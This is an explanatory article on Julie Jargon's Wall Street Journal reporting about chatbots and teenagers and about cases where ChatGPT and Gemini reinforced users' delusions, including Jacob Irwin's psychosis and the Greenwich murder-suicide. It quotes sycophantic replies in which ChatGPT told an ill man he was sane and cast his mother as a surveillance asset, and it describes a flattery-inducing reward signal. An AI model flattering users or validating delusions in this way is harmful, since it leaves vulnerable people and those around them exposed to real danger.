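# Julie Jargon's Wall Street Journal reporting on chatbot delusions and teenagers' AI companions

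## Julie Jargon's column and her reporting on teenagers and chatbots

Julie Jargon is an American journalist who writes the Family & Tech column at The Wall Street Journal. In 2025 and 2026 she reported three cases in which a chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. Jacob Irwin, who used OpenAI's ChatGPT, came to believe he had made a scientific breakthrough and went to hospital with psychosis. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who also used ChatGPT, killed his mother and himself. Jonathan Gavalas fell in love with a persona of Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide. Earlier in 2025 Jargon had written much more hopeful columns about chatbots that schools and a phone company were offering to children.

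### From the food beat to family technology

Jargon's first job after college was covering education and local politics for the Boulder Planet, a Colorado newspaper that has since closed. She then joined Westword, the Denver weekly. She told the parenting site Newtown Moms during the pandemic that at Westword she broke the story of the US Air Force Academy punishing female cadets who reported sexual assaults by male cadets. The story won her the Livingston Award for Young Journalists. She called it the hardest story she had covered, partly because frightened sources kept changing their minds about coming forward.

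After working at Crain's Chicago Business, Jargon joined the Journal's Chicago office in 2007 to report on the food industry. FOSI's *Julie Jargon*, a short biography from the Family Online Safety Institute, gives her beat as packaged food and restaurants, and she covered companies such as Starbucks, McDonald's and Papa John's. In February 2019 the Journal told its staff that she would become its "Tech & Families" columnist, and *Jargon becomes WSJ’s tech and families columnist* (Roush, 2019) reproduced the announcement. The column began on April 2, 2019, as "Family and Tech", according to The Star's *Addiction to videogames is no simple thing* (2019).

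Jason Anders, the Journal's chief news editor, wrote in the announcement that Jargon would write about how technology is changing "our most important relationships". A chatbot that a teenager treats as a friend fits that description. Jargon told Newtown Moms that the biggest misconception about screen time is that it is all the same and therefore all bad, and that she preferred teaching children to use technology responsibly over restricting it heavily.

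*The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, an Online News Association awards page, describes how Jargon and her colleague Sam Schechner turned to chatbots when ChatGPT took off, after years of covering the effects of TikTok, Instagram and similar apps, particularly on teenagers. Jargon started interviewing people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and her profile of Irwin appeared in July 2025. A tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, led her to Soelberg, and her coverage of Soelberg brought in the tip about Gavalas. The Journal wrote this account for prize judges, so its claims to have been first need independent confirmation, but it is good evidence of how the stories came about.

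### Sycophancy and the update OpenAI withdrew

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. It was central to an August 2025 Journal report by Schechner and the data reporter Sam Kessler on publicly posted ChatGPT conversations. Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats* summarises one exchange of hundreds of queries, in which ChatGPT confirmed that it was in contact with extraterrestrials and told the user they were a "Starseed" from the planet "Lyra". The experts in the report linked such exchanges to the chatbot's tendency to compliment and agree with users, which they said was engineered.

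A few months earlier, in posts on April 29 and May 2, 2025, OpenAI had explained in unusual detail how this engineering can go wrong. On April 25 the company had released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Developers train a model partly with reward signals, scores that mark some answers as better than others. For this update OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

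OpenAI's usual tests had missed the problem, and so had a trial with a small group of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update. The company added that ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from earlier chats into new ones, could make the sycophancy worse in some cases. It also acknowledged that a chatbot which validates doubts or fuels anger raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI still had a commercial reason to make a chatbot people like, and it is hard to do that without also making the chatbot agreeable.

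Journalists and clinicians use "AI psychosis" as shorthand for delusions or mania that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. An AI companion is a chatbot used as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some products are made for this purpose. Child Mind Institute's *AI chatbots and teens* gives Replika and Character.AI as examples, on which users design a character and then talk to it. A general assistant such as ChatGPT also counts as a companion when someone uses it this way.

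### How teenagers use chatbots

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, surveyed American teenagers about AI companions in 2025. The Child Mind Institute reports that 72 percent had tried one and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Trying a companion does not mean depending on it. Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* adds that 19 percent of those who had ever used one spent at least as much time with it as with their real friends. That is about one in seven of all the teenagers surveyed, which is still a large number of children but far fewer than the 72 percent who had tried a companion.

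The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* draws on a survey of general chatbot use among nearly 3,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. Learning was the main use in all three countries, and a majority said chatbots helped them understand material more deeply. The worry about companionship is that teenagers may be prone to experience a simulated relationship as real because they are still forming a sense of who they are and often crave approval, according to PhillyVoice's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026).

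In 2023, Snapchat added a chatbot called My AI to its messaging app, which many teenagers use. Common Sense Media's risk assessment, *My AI*, notes that a fifth of Snapchat's users are 13 to 17, and that the chatbot comes free with the app but users need a paid subscription to remove it. The assessment also criticizes My AI for being always available and quick to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post, not Jargon, ran the best-known test of My AI. He told the chatbot it was talking to a 15-year-old, and the rules and filters meant to prevent harm soon failed, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat’s AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*.

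### A helpline chatbot goes off script

The Journal covered a more instructive failure that spring, in two reports that the AI Incident Database reproduces without a byline. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. University researchers had built Tessa to select prewritten answers using a decision tree, so it could give only answers they had approved. They had tested that version in a clinical trial with good results. But over the Memorial Day weekend of 2023, Tessa gave dieting advice to people who had come to NEDA.

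The first report, The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), did not establish the cause. Michiel Rauws, chief executive of Cass, the company that ran Tessa, would not say whether the chatbot had generative features, which compose new answers. In the follow-up, The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), he said Cass had added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022, and that its contract allowed this. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, replied that nobody had consulted the charity and that it believed the original closed system was still running. NEDA took Tessa offline.

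Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged that weekend, or one in a thousand. Wendy Oliver-Pyatt, who runs an eating-disorder treatment company, told the Journal that even so few errors could be very dangerous for people with these illnesses. Cass itself judged which messages were unhealthy, and many of the messages exchanged came from people deliberately testing the chatbot after reading about it.

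### Troodi and Sonny

Jargon's first column of 2025 on the subject, *A Mental-Health Chatbot Becomes Children's Confidant*, came out on January 14 (Jargon, 2025). It described Troodi, a mental-health chatbot built into phones that the company Troomi sells for children. Jargon interviewed Taylee Johnson, a 14-year-old near Nashville, who had told Troodi about her worries about moving house and an upcoming science test. Taylee liked that the chatbot validated her feelings and was available when her parents were asleep. Her mother, Amber, said Troodi put things in a way her daughter would accept. Other parents told Jargon that it gave much the same advice they would about stress and getting along with people, and that advice is sometimes easier to accept from a neutral party.

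Taylee also said that she sometimes forgot Troodi was not a real person. PhillyVoice describes this confusion as a risk for her age group, though in January 2025 it could have seemed charming. A child who finds validation helpful would have trouble noticing when a chatbot validates something it should not. Nothing Jargon reported suggests that Troodi did this with Taylee, whose worries were ordinary.

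*School Counselors Not Available?* (Jargon, 2025) describes Sonny, a texting service that the start-up Sonar Mental Health sells to school districts. The column, dated February 22, also ran as "When There's No School Counselor, There's a Bot". When a student writes to Sonny, the AI suggests a reply, and a staff member sends it, edits it or writes a different one. The AI also reminds staff to check in with students who have gone quiet. If a student mentions wanting to hurt themselves or someone else, Sonar alerts parents, school administrators and, if necessary, the police. Otherwise staff keep the conversations private. Districts pay $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

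Michelle Herrera Rojas, a 17-year-old in Richmond, California, told Jargon that a message from Sonny asking about her college applications had made her feel that someone cared. She had recently lost a cousin, and Sonny told her that distraction was a normal way of coping and encouraged her to keep working while giving herself time to mourn. She also used it when she feared she was wearing out her friends by going over the same situation repeatedly. Such support helps a lonely teenager at one in the morning, but no friend could match it, which is one reason to want an adult to read the conversations too.

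The schools Jargon spoke to were pleased. Berryville High School in Arkansas has two counsellors for 565 students. That is better than the national average she cites of one for every 376, but Ashley Sharp, who helped bring Sonny in, said it was not enough. At the school, 175 students had signed up, and 53 percent of them texted several times a month. Sharp reported a 26 percent drop in behaviour infractions since Sonny's arrival. This is weak evidence of Sonny's effect, because the figure covers less than a school year at one school, has no comparison group, and comes from someone who had championed the service. An official in Marysville, Michigan, gave a more concrete result: within about a month of starting, the district had been able to get help to a student who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

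Jargon did not test Sonny herself. She raised the obvious concerns with Drew Barvir, Sonar's chief executive, who said the company tells schools and students that Sonny is not a therapist. He also said Sonny often encourages students to talk to the people in their lives. Bonnie Mitchell, a counsellor who has studied AI in mental health, was sceptical. She said a therapist can read body language, while an AI depends on what people tell it and "can be fooled". The Journal corrected two errors on the day of publication. Sonny was available to more than 4,500 students, not in 4,500 schools, and it closed at 2 a.m. Eastern time, not 2 p.m.

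*Phoning a “friend”*, Candice Watters's opinion piece in the Christian magazine WORLD, criticized Sonny. Using Jargon's numbers, Watters argued that six people working in shifts and following 15 to 25 chats at a time could not look after 4,500 students, so Sonny had to be far more AI than human. Her argument is weaker than it looks, because 4,500 is the number of students who *could* use Sonny. If other schools resembled Berryville, roughly 740 students would text several times a month, spread over 18 hours a day, and six people might manage that. Her objection to the staff's qualifications is stronger. According to Sonar's website, the staff who read the chats are in their twenties and are not licensed mental-health professionals, and the licensed experts are less directly involved. Jargon had described staff "with backgrounds in psychology, social work and crisis-line support", which could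 easily lead a parent to overestimate their qualifications.

Later evidence favours AI mental-health apps that are made for schools and keep humans involved. Prothero (2026) reported in Education Week that these apps did much better than those sold directly to consumers in a risk assessment by Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. The assessors described the market as unregulated and capable of harming teenagers.

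### Character.AI shuts out minors

By November 2025, Character.AI was restricting teenagers' use of its AI companions. After the deaths of two teenage users and growing pressure from regulators and clinicians, the company first limited under-18s to two hours a day and then ended open-ended chat for them altogether. The Journal reported the change in "Teens Are Saying Tearful Goodbyes to Their AI Companions". Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025) summarises what appears to be the same reporting and credits the newspaper, but doesn't name Jargon or any other reporter.

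Teenagers told the Journal that they had relied on the characters for comfort when they could not talk to friends or a therapist. One 13-year-old said she was losing her memories with them. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, said that trouble logging off did not mean something was wrong with the teenager: "It means the tech worked exactly as designed." Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, said the decision had not been very hard because staff had seen teenagers chatting for hours at a time or steering towards restricted topics. The company apologised to its young users, gave them time to download their chat histories and added links to support services. Mental-health professionals warned CNBC that a sudden cut-off could distress users who had become dependent. It is unclear how many users were distressed, because the teenagers who post about their grief on Reddit are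 not a random sample.

The conversations still existed after the ban. Early in 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. It filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 state attorneys general moved to block a sale because of the intimate chats involved. The attorneys general say that 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors.

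The auction went ahead anyway, and in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a December 2 statement, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models, at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the bidder. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts. Character.AI says the new owner is committed to maintaining its safety standards. State regulators were still objecting in early December, and a court hearing on the sale was due later that month.

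## July 2025: Jacob Irwin and ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal published Jargon's profile of Irwin, *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse*, on July 20, 2025. Irwin was 30 and had worked in IT for local governments and law-enforcement agencies in Wisconsin. He is on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for a few years, mostly to troubleshoot IT problems. Late in 2024 he and his girlfriend of five years broke up, which left him badly hurt.

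### From a theory to a hospital stay

Irwin had a side interest in faster-than-light propulsion for spaceships, which no physicist has managed to design. In March 2025 he began discussing it with ChatGPT. He asked the chatbot to find flaws in his theory. By May it was telling him that the theory was right.

Irwin kept raising sensible doubts. He told ChatGPT that it sounded like a hype man, and it replied that he had survived heartbreak and rewritten physics, adding, "That's not hype. That's history." It also jokingly offered to bring back "RationalGPT" for a while. He planned to publish his paper on an open-access research site on May 24, his birthday. As the date approached, he wrote that he hoped he wasn't crazy. ChatGPT answered, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" That is untrue, and it is particularly bad to tell someone who is becoming ill, because they can then take each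 new doubt as further proof that they are sane.

His family asked how he had tested the theory, and he said he had run everything by ChatGPT. When he behaved erratically at his birthday party, his mother, Dawn Gajdosik, suggested that something might be wrong. Irwin told the chatbot, which replied that she had mistaken his ascent for a decline. By then he was hardly sleeping or eating. The chats show that when he asked whether he was unwell, ChatGPT again reassured him, answering, "Not by any clinical standard." Looking back, Irwin told Jargon that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears.

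On May 26 he acted aggressively towards his sister, and Gajdosik took him to the emergency room. Doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy and confidence, often with very little sleep, and in psychosis a person loses touch with reality. Irwin agreed to enter a mental-health hospital but signed himself out a day later against medical advice. On the drive home he threatened to jump out of the car. A county crisis team took him back, and he stayed for 17 days.

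Gajdosik talked to Irwin about other people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, and he gradually accepted that he was one of them. He deleted ChatGPT from his phone. In late June he had another manic episode and spent a few more days in hospital. By the time Jargon's article appeared, he had lost his job and was living with his parents while receiving outpatient care. He said he was doing much better.

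Jargon based this account on interviews with Irwin and his mother and on a full review of his chats from May 1 onwards. The chats are strong evidence for May because they record what Irwin and ChatGPT wrote at the time. The account of March and April relies on the family's memories, so it's less certain how Irwin first came to believe his theory. The article also discloses that News Corp, the Journal's owner, licenses content to OpenAI, though the coverage is not noticeably gentle toward the company.

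The exchanges that Jargon quotes took place in May, after OpenAI had begun withdrawing the April update to GPT-4o, so that update can't fully explain them. The version that OpenAI restored may already have been flattering enough to produce them, or the tone of earlier chats may have carried over through the memory feature, but the Journal's evidence isn't enough to tell which.

### What ChatGPT "admitted"

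The article's headline is based on ChatGPT's reply to a prompt from Gajdosik, who was reading through hundreds of pages of her son's chats. Without mentioning his condition, she typed "please self-report what went wrong". ChatGPT replied that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode". It also wrote that it had given an illusion of sentient companionship and should have regularly reminded Irwin that it was a language model without beliefs or feelings. According to the headline, ChatGPT admitted making the delusions worse, but it doesn't quite admit that in any of the sentences Jargon quotes.

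A person's admission is evidence because the person may remember what they did and why. A language model writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, based on the text in front of it and patterns learned in training. It cannot reliably look up why it produced an earlier answer. When someone asks what went wrong, it can interpret the transcript roughly as an outside reader could. It may have less information than that reader, because it can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Irwin's chats were very long.

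Gajdosik's prompt also assumed that something had gone wrong, and an apology is a likely reply to such a prompt. Futurism called the answer "almost certainly" another case of the chatbot telling people what they want to hear. If Gajdosik had asked why the conversations had been so productive, she might well have received a cheerful list of breakthroughs. It is also not very surprising that the reply mentioned mania before she did, since the chats contained Irwin's questions about whether he was crazy, his remarks about not sleeping and his mother's alarm.

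Irwin's lawyers later featured the self-report prominently in his lawsuit, and the copy they attached is a good reason to distrust such documents. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) lists six failures that ChatGPT supposedly admitted to Gajdosik, and presents the attachment as the same self-assessment. But the attachment is dated July 27, a week after the Journal's article, and lists eight failures in different words. It includes a promise never to do it again, which a chatbot cannot make about its future conversations. It refers to internal OpenAI publications that ChatGPT is unlikely to have seen. It also places the start of Irwin's mental health crisis between June 10 and 18, although the lawyers' chronology puts him in hospital from late May until June 12.

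The chat log is sufficient evidence against ChatGPT without the self-report. It shows what Irwin asked, what the chatbot answered, and that it repeatedly told a man who was becoming ill that he was fine. At most, the self-report adds that the model could write a sensible criticism of the conversation when asked. Neither document shows why ChatGPT answered as it did. To investigate that, someone could examine OpenAI's training and testing records or run the same messages through several versions of the model. The log also cannot show whether Irwin would have become manic anyway, after a painful breakup and with so little sleep.

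Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the chat log of Allan Brooks, a Canadian with a similar story, and found better evidence of what went wrong inside the company than a chatbot's description of itself. OpenAI had classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much. Adler told Fortune (2025) that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the harm he was suffering, they replied with advice about personalisation settings.

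### OpenAI's reply and a former employee's criticism

In the replies that The Wall Street Journal printed, OpenAI did not dispute the exchanges. A spokeswoman said the company knew that ChatGPT could feel more responsive and personal than earlier technologies, especially to vulnerable people, and that this raised the stakes. She said OpenAI was working to understand and reduce the ways the chatbot might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

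Andrea Vallone, a research lead on OpenAI's safety team, said the company was training ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress as they appear and developing ways to de-escalate such conversations. She said interactions like Irwin's were rare and therefore unfamiliar to the model. The article gives no figure for how often they occur.

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years and advised it on its readiness for highly capable AI before he left in 2024. He told Jargon there had been evidence for years that sycophancy was a safety risk, and that OpenAI and other companies had not made fixing it a priority. "That's being traded off against shipping new models," he said. He and Vallone could both be right, because manic episodes may be rare among users while flattery is common. Even then, rarity would be a poor excuse, because ChatGPT did not have to recognise mania to tell Irwin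 that his physics was wrong, and he had asked it to look for flaws. Since Brundage left in 2024, he did not witness the decisions OpenAI made in spring 2025.

### Looking for the pattern in public chats

Vallone's claim that such cases were rare was hard for outsiders to check, but the August report by Jargon's colleagues Schechner and Kessler offered some evidence. Schechner had been talking to academics and medical staff about chatbot-related mania when he heard that a huge number of ChatGPT logs might be publicly available online and indexed by search engines. He asked Kessler to help find and collect them, according to the Online News Association awards page.

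They collected thousands of chats and found dozens in which ChatGPT validated a user's delusions or added new ones, as Landymore reports in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. The recurring themes were religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries like Irwin's. The chats are stronger evidence than a single profile because the users had presumably never met, yet their conversations went wrong in similar ways. That makes it hard to attribute Irwin's experience to his personality or his particular theory.

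Dozens out of thousands can't be treated as a rate, because the chats were not a random sample. Landymore calls the collection a "random assortment", but it included only chats that had become public, and people don't publish their chats at random. Users who believe they have received a cosmic revelation may be keen to share it, which would make delusions look too common, while those who have grown frightened or secretive may share nothing, which would make delusions look too rare. Nobody knows which effect is larger. One user may also account for several chats, so even a perfect count of conversations wouldn't give the number of people affected.

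The text of a chat also doesn't reliably show what the user believes. Irwin's log read like an elaborate role-play, and Jargon learned only by interviewing him that he had meant it literally. For most of the public logs, there was no parent to call or medical record to read.

The Journal's prize entry claims that the longer users talked to the bots, the greater their chance of being steered into delusion, which is more than such a sample can show. The claim is plausible and fits Irwin's case, but establishing it would require comparing long and short conversations from a representative group of users. Two reporters working with public pages could not make that comparison, though OpenAI could with its own records.

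### Irwin's lawsuit

On November 6, 2025, Irwin sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The suit was one of seven that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed in California that day, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven people had died by suicide, according to Ortutay's *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025). Brooks was another plaintiff. The suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

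Irwin's lawyers add many details to Jargon's reporting, most of them still allegations. They say that he sent ChatGPT more than 3,505 messages in total, including 467 on May 18 and 19 and another 1,460 on May 21 and 22, or about one every two minutes around the clock. If all these figures count the same thing, he sent over half of the messages in those four days. The numbers suggest how completely the chatbot had taken over his life, but they are weaker evidence that it made him ill, because mania also causes frantic messaging and sleeplessness. The lawyers also quote a June 18 diagnosis that bears more directly on the cause, in which a psychiatrist found brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

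They also describe why the theory felt so urgent. ChatGPT allegedly helped Irwin draw up a ten-year plan for technology to restore his sick grandfather to health. Its memory feature had allegedly stored a summary of his breakup, depression and supposed discoveries, which it used in later replies.

At the end of Jargon's profile, Irwin was feeling better and wanted to stay away from ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law Project, he went back into hospital on July 25, five days after the article, and stayed until August 26. On July 26 he was using ChatGPT again, and it greeted him as "you glorious maniac". Gajdosik had meanwhile written to OpenAI asking for help with the cost of his care. The lawyers allege that the company was mainly interested in studying him to improve its models, and that the talks dragged on for six weeks.

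Some of the figures need checking. The lawyers say Irwin spent 63 days in hospital, but the stays they list add up to 57 at most. They give his normal use of ChatGPT as 10 to 20 messages a day in one passage and 5 in another. They also say ChatGPT validated his delusions at least 1,298 times, but they don't explain where they give that figure how it was counted.

OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, Steakin reports in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (2025). A spokesperson said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support.

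Irwin wants damages and changes to the product, including clear warnings about psychological dependency and a system that alerts users' emergency contacts when they express delusional beliefs. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* includes claims of strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. On February 3, 2026, a judge combined his case with eleven others for joint handling, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported this, and two other plaintiffs opposed it.

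By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. If the court agrees, Irwin would lose his strict-liability claims and have to rely on the others, such as negligence, which requires showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

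## August 2025 to March 2026: the Greenwich murder-suicide and the Gemini case

On August 5, 2025, sixteen days after Jargon's profile of Irwin appeared, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Suzanne Eberson Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, dead in the house they shared. Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself. His former employers included Yahoo, Netscape and EarthLink, and he had not had a job since 2021. A Greenwich resident tipped off Jargon, according to the Online News Association awards page, and she and Kessler then found that Soelberg had been posting his conversations with ChatGPT online for months.

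### What Soelberg posted

The Wall Street Journal published their article, *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), later that month. They worked from nearly 23 hours of Soelberg's Instagram and YouTube videos, 72 pages of police reports, public records, and interviews with friends and neighbours. They did not have his full chat log, whereas Jargon had read all of Irwin's chats from May 1 onwards. The videos show Soelberg scrolling through chats he had chosen himself, and because he felt that ChatGPT had vindicated him, he had little reason to film any replies in which it disagreed. The videos are therefore good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote in those chats, but poor evidence of how often it wrote such things.

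Soelberg first posted about AI in October 2024, in videos comparing different chatbots. By May 2025 his chats were becoming more delusional, and in July he uploaded more than 60 videos, most showing ChatGPT conversations. He called the chatbot Bobby and came to believe he had brought it to life.

In one exchange, Soelberg uploaded a receipt for Chinese food and asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages. It praised his eye and said the receipt needed a "full forensic-textual glyph analysis". It then claimed to find references to his mother, whom he lived with, and to his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

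He also suspected the printer he shared with his mother, because it blinked when he walked past. ChatGPT told him to disconnect it, move it to another room and watch how she reacted. If she got angry immediately, he should write down the time, her words and their intensity. ChatGPT added that she was protecting something whether she was "complicit or unaware", so no reaction could have cleared her. Most people would be annoyed if someone kept turning off their printer, but when Adams got angry about it, ChatGPT called her response "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

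Soelberg then accused his mother and one of her friends of trying to poison him with a psychedelic drug through his car's air vents. ChatGPT said it believed him, and that his mother's involvement would make the betrayal worse. He sometimes looked for a second opinion, as Irwin had, but he asked ChatGPT for it. When he requested an assessment because he wanted an objective third party's view, ChatGPT, with no clinical basis, produced a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his delusion risk score "near zero".

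Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed Soelberg's accounts for the Journal and recognised common themes of psychosis, such as persecution and a special mission. In the past year, Sakata had treated 12 patients who had gone to hospital with mental-health emergencies involving AI. He told the Journal that psychosis thrives "when reality stops pushing back", and that chatbots generally don't push back.

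### His earlier crises and ChatGPT's advice to seek help

Soelberg's troubles began long before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He moved in with his mother in 2018 after a divorce, and the police reports, which start late that year, describe alcoholism and repeated suicide threats and attempts. Several people had reported him for threatening to harm himself or others. In July 2019 police arrested him after a report that he was ramming parked cars, one of which belonged to someone with a protective order against him, according to the Greenwich Free Press article *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions*. Adams had told friends she wanted him to move out.

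It is therefore quite possible that Soelberg would have become dangerous without a chatbot. His history does less to explain why he came to see his mother as an enemy. In the Journal's summary, the police reports describe drinking, threats and self-harm, but no belief that she was spying on him. The order of events is also unclear. In December 2024, he told Mike Schmitt, a childhood friend who had been trying to help him, that he had a connection to the divine. He was already using chatbots by then, but the worst of the chats came months later. Schmitt said he couldn't accept the claim, and Soelberg ended the friendship. In the chats Soelberg posted, ChatGPT didn't object in this way, and he kept using it.

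OpenAI told the Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, Jargon and Kessler found that it had suggested he contact emergency services about the alleged poisoning. This counts slightly in ChatGPT's favour, but Soelberg needed someone to suggest that the poisoning might not have happened. Calling an ambulance is sensible advice for someone who has been poisoned, so it could also have confirmed to him that the poisoning was real.

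### How a false story can last for months

Jargon and Kessler also tried to explain how ChatGPT kept to the same story across conversations. A screen capture that Soelberg posted appears to show what ChatGPT's memory feature had saved, including a description of "Bobby Zenith", a friendly man in a baseball shirt and a backward cap. So when Soelberg opened a new chat, ChatGPT probably already had details of the story and didn't respond as a neutral assistant would.

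Saved details take up part of the model's limited context window. The Wall Street Journal reports that memories can clog this window with false or bizarre material, and that the model's answers can then drift further from reality over a long conversation. The likely reason is that a model writes replies to fit the text it has. If that text treats a conspiracy as established, the next reply will tend to do so as well. That reply then becomes part of the text, which makes later replies more likely to continue the conspiracy. AI experts whom the article doesn't name also said that memory features can make a chatbot more likely to hallucinate, or invent false information.

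OpenAI had conceded part of this in May 2025, when it said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. "Clog" is slightly misleading, though, because one false entry could distort a model's answers even when the window has plenty of room left.

It is unclear how far this explains Soelberg's chats. The reporters could not tell whether he had also switched on a second setting, which lets ChatGPT draw on all past conversations. Without the full log, outsiders can't trace a particular reply to a particular memory. Soelberg also kept raising the plot himself, and a sufficiently agreeable chatbot would have gone along with him even in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI had made some changes meant to reduce sycophancy before these conversations, but they evidently weren't enough.

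### "The first documented murder"

The article's most repeated claim is that this "appears to be the first documented murder" involving a troubled person who had used an AI chatbot extensively. Jargon and Kessler's careful wording means only that they knew of no earlier recorded case in which a murder and heavy chatbot use occurred together, not that the chatbot caused the murder. Earlier cases may have gone unrecorded, since a killer who never posted his chats might leave no public trace of them.

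The claim, taken literally, is also less remarkable than it sounds. Plaintiffs' lawyers in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Some people in a group that large will commit murder regardless of what ChatGPT tells them. The Greenwich case is important because ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed a man's suspicions of the person he went on to kill.

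Some other outlets were less cautious than the Journal. Newser's *This Tragic Murder-Suicide Has an AI Component* quoted the sentence accurately and named both reporters, but Gizmodo's *Connecticut Man’s Case Believed to Be First Murder-Suicide Associated With AI Psychosis* credited the Journal with identifying potentially the first homicide "fueled by" a disturbed person's use of AI, a claim about cause. It also described Soelberg's mental illness as untreated, although the Journal had not reported whether he was receiving treatment. A New York television station's headline described ChatGPT as "believed to have played role" in the deaths, without making clear who believed it.

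The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1204* has "allegedly" in its title, but an automatic classification further down the page lists AI as the main cause. The Journal also eventually strengthened its wording, calling the case "the first known killing linked to an AI chatbot" in its prize entry. "Linked to" is vague enough to defend, but many readers will take it to mean "caused by".

### The lawsuits over the Greenwich deaths

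On December 11, 2025, Adams's estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first wrongful-death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft, and the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The estate wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT.

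Its lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week, that Altman overrode objections, and that Microsoft approved the release despite knowing about the shortened tests. They also say ChatGPT identified delivery drivers, police officers and a woman who had been on one date with Soelberg as enemies. They argue that no warning on Soelberg's screen could have protected Adams, because she never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son.

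Soelberg's son Erik supported the suit. He said ChatGPT had pushed forward "my father's darkest delusions" and cut his father off from the real world, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son* (2025). OpenAI did not address the merits of the suit. It called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking", the phrase it had used a month earlier about Irwin's suit and the others filed with it, and listed improvements such as wider access to crisis hotlines and sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Microsoft did not immediately respond to the reporters.

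Only some of Soelberg's chats are public, and Collins and colleagues report that those contain no specific discussion of him killing himself or his mother. The estate's lawyers claim that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental-health professional. That may be true, even though it mentioned emergency services, but they can't know it from the videos alone. OpenAI could settle the matter with the full log, but the lawyers say it has refused to hand the log over, citing confidentiality. There may be good privacy reasons for such refusals in general, but they are weaker when the user is dead and his own estate is also suing.

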